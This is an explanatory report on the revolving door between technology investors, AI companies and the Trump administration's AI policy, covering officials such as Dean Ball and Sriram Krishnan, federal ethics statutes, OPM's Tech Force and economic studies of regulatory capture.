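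The officials may already have believed in these policies. As chief technology officer in the first Trump administration, Kratsios promoted a "light-touch" approach that would avoid needlessly hampering AI. He joined Scale afterwards, so he can't have got that view from there. But he had come to government from Peter Thiel's investment firm, so his first-term record doesn't rule out the influence of investors in general. Ball had also published his views before OSTP hired him.

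Scale's position was less hostile to oversight than the administration's. In a letter to Congress before Trump returned to office, Scale AI (2024) asked for a law authorising the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and for Congress to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The administration kept the institute, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and gave it a large role in the plan. Scale had a commercial interest in keeping the institute, since it has helped develop the institute's ways of evaluating models. But ARI and Anthropic also wanted to keep it.

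A second explanation is that the policy came from Trump's own programme. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and Trump did so on his first day back in office. His January 2025 order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI set the plan's direction before the Senate confirmed Kratsios or OSTP hired Ball. Donors may have influenced the platform, but the appointees did not yet hold government posts from which to influence it.

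The third is money and access. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $2.5 million to a group supporting Trump's 2024 campaign and $12.5 million to Fairshake, a political fund that backs pro-cryptocurrency candidates, according to the Revolving Door Project. In 2025 Andreessen gave another $11.9 million to Fairshake and $12.5 million to Leading the Future, its counterpart for AI. The Revolving Door Project puts a16z's spending on lobbying Congress at only $30,000 in 2023 and $100,000 in 2024. Those figures are probably incomplete, since the 2023 figure covers little beyond AI in health care and the approval of drugs and devices.

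Andreessen can reach the administration without going through a former partner, because he now sits on the president's council of science advisers, which Kratsios and Sacks chair. Nvidia is an even clearer example of influence without the revolving door. None of the four officials used to work there, yet the company secured permission to sell advanced chips to China in return for giving the government a share of the revenue. Huang told the podcaster Joe Rogan that administration officials were available "every single time I called".

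The written submissions may have mattered least. Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and found that businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in submissions of the same length. Some earlier studies they cite found that well-funded businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules, while large computational studies found at best weak links between commenters' requests and the results. If a16z influenced the plan, it probably did so more through its relationships than through its submission.

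Researchers would need data on many companies to separate an appointee's effect from other influences. They could compare companies whose former employees enter an agency with similar companies that have nobody there, and check whether the first group then wins more contracts or lighter rules. The comparison could still mislead, because an administration may hire from companies it already favours. Four officials in one administration are too few for such a test.

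### Where investors lost

The administration also made decisions that technology investors had not asked for or had opposed. IAPP found that only a few organisations had made "woke AI" a priority in their comments, yet it became a prominent part of the plan and the subject of a binding order. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had warned that government efforts against ideological bias in AI could stifle experimentation. Contractors now have to satisfy officials about political bias in their models, a requirement that would be unexpected if the industry had written the plan.

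On immigration, the industry's wishes conflicted with those of Trump's supporters, and the industry lost. Google and the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, asked for easier visas for AI specialists. Before taking office, Krishnan had called for an end to country limits on green cards, which caused much of the anger over his appointment. The plan contains nothing on visas.

The administration was also willing to use its powers against a leading AI company. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes an order on AI innovation and security and a companion memorandum on national security, both issued by the White House in 2026. Neither mentioned export controls, but the Commerce Department imposed them on Anthropic that June. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that policy served every AI investor. It is weaker evidence against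 the suspicion about a16z, because the firm owns a stake in Anthropic's rival OpenAI, although no evidence has emerged that Krishnan sought the controls for that reason.

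## Where they went next and the incentives this creates

Two of the four officials have left government. Ball left OSTP in August 2025 and joined OpenAI almost eleven months later. Krishnan left the White House in June 2026 and is reportedly raising a venture fund. Kratsios still runs OSTP and Kupor still runs OPM.

The hope of such a job may affect how officials write policy, and those who get one may use their government contacts to help their new employer. The law deals mainly with the use of contacts.

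### What the law forbids

The main statute, 18 U.S.C. § 207, leaves former officials free to take almost any job but limits whom they may contact. A former official commits a crime if he tries to influence a federal agency or court on someone else's behalf about a matter he worked on personally and substantially. This ban is permanent but covers only matters with specific parties, such as a contract, a licence or an investigation. If the matter was merely pending under his responsibility during his last year in government, the ban lasts two years.

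The requirement of specific parties makes § 207 narrower than § 208, the conflict rule for serving officials, which can also cover a general rule aimed at one industry. The AI Action Plan was national policy with no parties to it, so Ball's work on it doesn't stop him from arguing about it with the government for OpenAI. Krishnan, however, helped broker an agreement in May 2026 under which Google, Microsoft and xAI give the government early access to new models for a 30-day review, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*. That agreement has specific parties, so he probably can't ever represent one of the companies to the government over it, though he may still buy shares in all three.

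Senior officials also face a one-year cooling-off period, during which they may not ask their former agency to act on any matter for someone else, even one they never worked on. Most staff count as senior only if their pay reaches a threshold, which was about $195,000 in 2025. OGE's inspection suggests that Ball and Krishnan earned too little on arrival even to file public disclosures, so the cooling-off period probably didn't apply to Ball. It may apply to Krishnan if his pay rose later. Kupor will face the one-year ban when he leaves. Kratsios will face a two-year ban that also covers contact with top appointees at other agencies, because the statute is stricter for the best-paid posts in the Executive Office of the President.

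Former officials under these bans may usually still give advice behind the scenes. They can tell their company's lobbyists whom to call and which argument will work, as long as they don't make the call themselves. The Biden ethics pledge, which Trump scrapped, had also barred senior appointees from helping others make contacts that the appointees could not make themselves for a year after leaving office. Former officials can also lobby Congress, because the bans cover only the executive branch and the courts. This is a large gap for AI policy, since a general override of state laws needs an act of Congress.

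Once an official starts negotiating for a job while still in office, § 208 treats the prospective employer's financial interests as his own, and he must stay out of particular matters that affect them. No rule covers an official who merely hopes for an offer.

### Ball's route to OpenAI

Ball left within weeks of the AI Action Plan's publication and became a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a technology-policy think tank. His other work, according to *Biography*, included fellowships at the Heritage Foundation and the AI-policy group Fathom, a visiting lectureship at Yale Law School, and advising METR, which evaluates the abilities of AI models. He was back in the think-tank world for most of a year before he joined an AI developer.

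In *That Untravell'd World*, Ball (2026) wrote that he was going to OpenAI because he had come to believe that the companies building the most advanced models would make many of the important decisions about governing AI themselves, and that he could not develop his ideas further without seeing one from the inside. He had been considering such a move for a few months when OpenAI approached him. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* reports that, when asked why he chose that company, he praised its technical breakthroughs and its staff.

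On 6 July 2026 he became head of Strategic Futures, a new OpenAI team that reports to the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. The team works on legislative proposals and OpenAI's internal rules, and its subjects include catastrophic risk, the effect of AI on jobs, and relations between AI companies and governments.

The timing counts in Ball's favour. He says the offer came long after he left government, and no evidence has emerged that he discussed a job with OpenAI while drafting the plan. But OpenAI had commercial reasons to want him. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, treated the appointment as part of the company's preparations to list on the stock market. Kwon said he valued Ball's thinking on risk and governance and expected some disagreement. OpenAI may have wanted him for both reasons, because future rules will affect what the company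 is worth and Ball knows how officials think about them.

Ball made editorial independence a condition of taking the job. With some exceptions, nobody at OpenAI would approve or edit his newsletter, his posts on X or his forthcoming book. But he didn't expect any stark disagreement, because he and the company's leaders shared many objectives. This weakens the promise somewhat, since OpenAI has little reason to edit someone who agrees with it.

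Dean Ball also remains a non-resident senior fellow at FAI. Graves and Bodach (2026), in *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures*, called the new arrangement "closer to an expansion of our relationship than an exit". Audiences who hear him introduced as a think-tank fellow should also know that OpenAI pays his salary.

Ball's published writing at OpenAI so far doesn't read like lobbying. In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), he described his team's main concern as the concentration of power. He argued that governments have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate, and that AI may remove that need. He wanted the law to favour individuals and small organisations where possible, and wrote that no single company or oligopoly should control the economy. OpenAI could find those principles inconvenient, but they are very broad, and the team's proposals on specific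 bills will be a better test. He was still in the job in November, when he published *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay adapted from a Harvard lecture.

### The dispute over Chinese open models

Ball had been at OpenAI for eleven days when he wrote a long post about Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. K3 is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. Dellinger (2026) reported in *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* that Ball called such models "effectively ungovernable" and "inherently decelerationist". His economic argument was that free models discourage companies from investing in better ones.

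Ball also predicted that the Trump administration would try to keep American companies from using Chinese models. He wrote that it wouldn't need a ban, because a warning about possible hidden backdoors would be enough: "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off."

Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* reported that Sacks responded by asking whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture to benefit his new employer, and that Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense, called Ball the AI industry's "supreme village idiot". Ball had argued that the Pentagon and other agencies had already sent companies a message by blocking their own staff from using Chinese AI. Michael objected that this was the result of a "democratic process". Ball then said he had not meant that "ill-justified soft-law discouragement of Chinese AI" was a good idea.

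The post reads more like a forecast than a recommendation, though Ball made it easy to misread by calling the tactic the administration's "best strategy". Dellinger thought Ball's real objection was that open models hurt OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI does have a commercial interest, since it earns its money mainly from models it doesn't give away and would benefit if banks and hospitals avoided a free Chinese rival.

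It is less clear that the job changed Ball's opinion. His hostility may be less of a reversal than it looks. The plan he had drafted a year earlier supported American open models, partly to compete with Chinese ones, and he said in the July post that he "might be fine" with open release at K3's level of risk. His general answer to such suspicions is that his writing remains his own. That may well be true, but nobody can check what he would have written as a full-time fellow at FAI.

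OpenAI's conduct gives Sacks's accusation only limited support. Nvidia organised an open letter defending open-weight models, and OpenAI signed it a few days later, after its absence had attracted attention, according to Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*. A company campaigning to eliminate open models would probably not have signed, although a signature given under public pressure is weak evidence of support. Sacks was also not a neutral judge, as an investor in hundreds of companies with ties to AI.

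The quarrel also makes it less clear that companies hire former officials for their access. Within two weeks of starting, Ball had publicly fallen out with two influential figures in the administration's AI policy, and Axios wrote that the row could bring OpenAI more scrutiny.

### Krishnan's fund

The South China Morning Post reported that Krishnan announced his departure on 6 June 2026 without giving a reason. He wrote that after a break he would help tackle "some of the large challenges facing America on AI". The Next Web reported that he was starting an institution focused on AI policy.

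Four months later, The Information's *Ex-Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishnan Targets Raising a $500 Million Venture Fund* cited three unnamed people who said he was raising an AI fund of that size. It would invest in growth-stage and later-stage companies. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *特朗普前AI顾问斯里拉姆・克里希南拟募集5亿美元AI风投基金* (2026) that Krishnan would be the only general partner and would favour American companies working on national security and cybersecurity. He would look for businesses that could cooperate with the government as aerospace companies do with NASA. In October the fund had no date for its launch or first closing, though one source said it planned to start investing by the end of the year. The 金融界 article doesn't mention the policy institution, which he may still intend to start.

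The potential reward is much larger than a government salary. Carried interest is usually about 20% of a fund's profit. If this fund raised $500 million and doubled it, the manager's share would be about $100 million, which a sole general partner would not have to split with other partners.

Krishnan had considered starting his own fund before he joined the administration, according to the three sources, so the White House job probably didn't give him the idea, but it may have helped him attract investors. One prospective investor told The Information that his experience as an operator, investor and policymaker would be very valuable to companies facing complex regulation, 金融界 reported. He already had experience as an operator and investor when he left a16z, and he gained the policymaking experience in a publicly funded job.

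The fund's planned focus on security also overlaps with the administration's work during his last months. After Anthropic released its Mythos model in April, officials became alarmed about AI's hacking abilities and drew up a voluntary testing scheme. But cybersecurity would have attracted almost any AI investor in 2026, so the overlap is weak evidence that he shaped policy to benefit a future fund. It would be more troubling if the fund held stakes in companies that his decisions had specifically favoured, but it has not yet named any investments.

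Krishnan may also keep a role in government policy. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishan Departs*, relaying a Bloomberg report, and the Revolving Door Project both cited a post by Sacks for the news that he would remain an adviser, while The Next Web attributed it to Krishnan himself. None of them explained what an "outside adviser" does. If Krishnan has a part-time government appointment, § 208 requires him to stay out of particular matters affecting his fund, but it doesn't apply if he only gives informal advice as a private citizen. Axios called Sacks an outside White House adviser in July, four months after he left his job as czar, but Sacks also co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, so his position doesn't settle the question.

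Other officials left around the same time. Sihao Huang went from OSTP to Anthropic, and Thomas Lind went from the Office of the National Cyber Director to OpenAI. Officials often leave before midterm elections, so the cluster of departures doesn't by itself suggest that they coordinated. Huang's move shows that Anthropic could still recruit from the administration while in conflict with it. 金融界 reported that Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures, was seeking $1 billion for a new fund.

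### Tech Force, a planned revolving door

Kupor's Tech Force makes movement between government and industry an explicit aim. OPM set out to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms, at salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000. Early-career engineers apply directly. Corporate partners can nominate experienced employees, who take leave from their companies to work in an agency. When their terms end, the early-career engineers can look for jobs at the partner companies, which have promised to consider them, and the nominees can return to their employers.

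Kupor defends the programme by arguing that the government has too few young technologists and can't attract them with the promise of a lifelong career. In his view, a short stint gives an agency skills it lacks and gives the engineer experience that a later employer will value, so a planned departure after two years needn't mean the agency has failed to keep someone. The U.S. Digital Service, which has recruited technologists for limited terms since 2014, is a respectable precedent. Tech Force adds an official list of prospective employers for engineers finishing their terms.

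CREW's complaint concerns Kupor's own investment in one of those companies, Robinhood. Selling his shares would not solve a wider problem with the programme's design. An engineer on leave from a cloud-computing company already has an arrangement to return, so § 208 bars him from helping an agency decide whether to buy that company's services. A recent graduate whom companies have only promised to consider for a job isn't negotiating with any of them, so the statute allows him to work on such a purchase even though he knows which companies might hire him in two years.

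Most junior engineers will have little say over contracts, which limits the danger. The experienced nominees will probably have more, and they may prefer their employers' products because they know them best. OPM could reduce these risks by publishing which company each nominee came from and barring all participants from purchasing decisions that involve partner companies.

### Whether future jobs change behaviour

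Economists have two main theories about how the prospect of an industry job affects officials. One is that they go easy on companies that might hire them. The other is that they work harder and enforce rules more strictly, because employers will pay for expertise and a reputation for winning. There is some evidence for both.

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied examiners at the U.S. patent office, many of whom later join the law firms that file patent applications. They compared each examiner's decisions on applications from his future employer and from other firms. Examiners granted roughly 13 to 18% more patents to the firms that later hired them. They were also more lenient towards other firms where they may have wanted to work, such as those near their old universities. Other inventors cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests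 that the extra grants went to weaker applications.

deHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal (2015) found mostly the opposite in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*. They followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Lawyers who later left for private law firms had generally pursued their cases more aggressively. There was some evidence of leniency among lawyers based in Washington who joined firms that defend clients against the commission.

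*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) also gives some support to the expertise theory. It used a large collection of public CVs to track moves between bank regulators and the private sector. More regulators left for industry when enforcement was intense, presumably because banks then had greater need of people who understood the rules. If banks mainly rewarded leniency, one would expect more departures when enforcement was light. These are patterns across states and years, so they can't rule out favours by individual regulators. Under the expertise theory, though, regulators may come to prefer complicated rules because they will later be able to charge for explaining them.

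The patent result probably applies best to Tech Force. Patent examiners handle many applications from identifiable firms, and Tech Force engineers may similarly advise on products from companies they know are hiring. The result applies less well to Ball and Krishnan, who worked with many others on a few broad policies, so researchers have no set of comparable decisions to check for favours to OpenAI or to companies that Krishnan might later fund.

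The studies of securities lawyers and bank regulators don't fit the two men neatly either, because neither enforced rules against companies. But the prospective investor's remark about Krishnan fits the expertise theory. Krishnan had favoured light regulation in office, and his experience there would be worth less to a fund if companies faced few rules.

Employers may also pay for contacts, which neither theory captures well. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) found that lobbyists who had worked for a U.S. senator saw their revenue fall by 24% when that senator left office, though they presumably knew as much about policy as before. Krishnan's contacts in the Trump administration could similarly lose value when Trump's term ends in January 2029, whereas a venture fund typically runs for about ten years.
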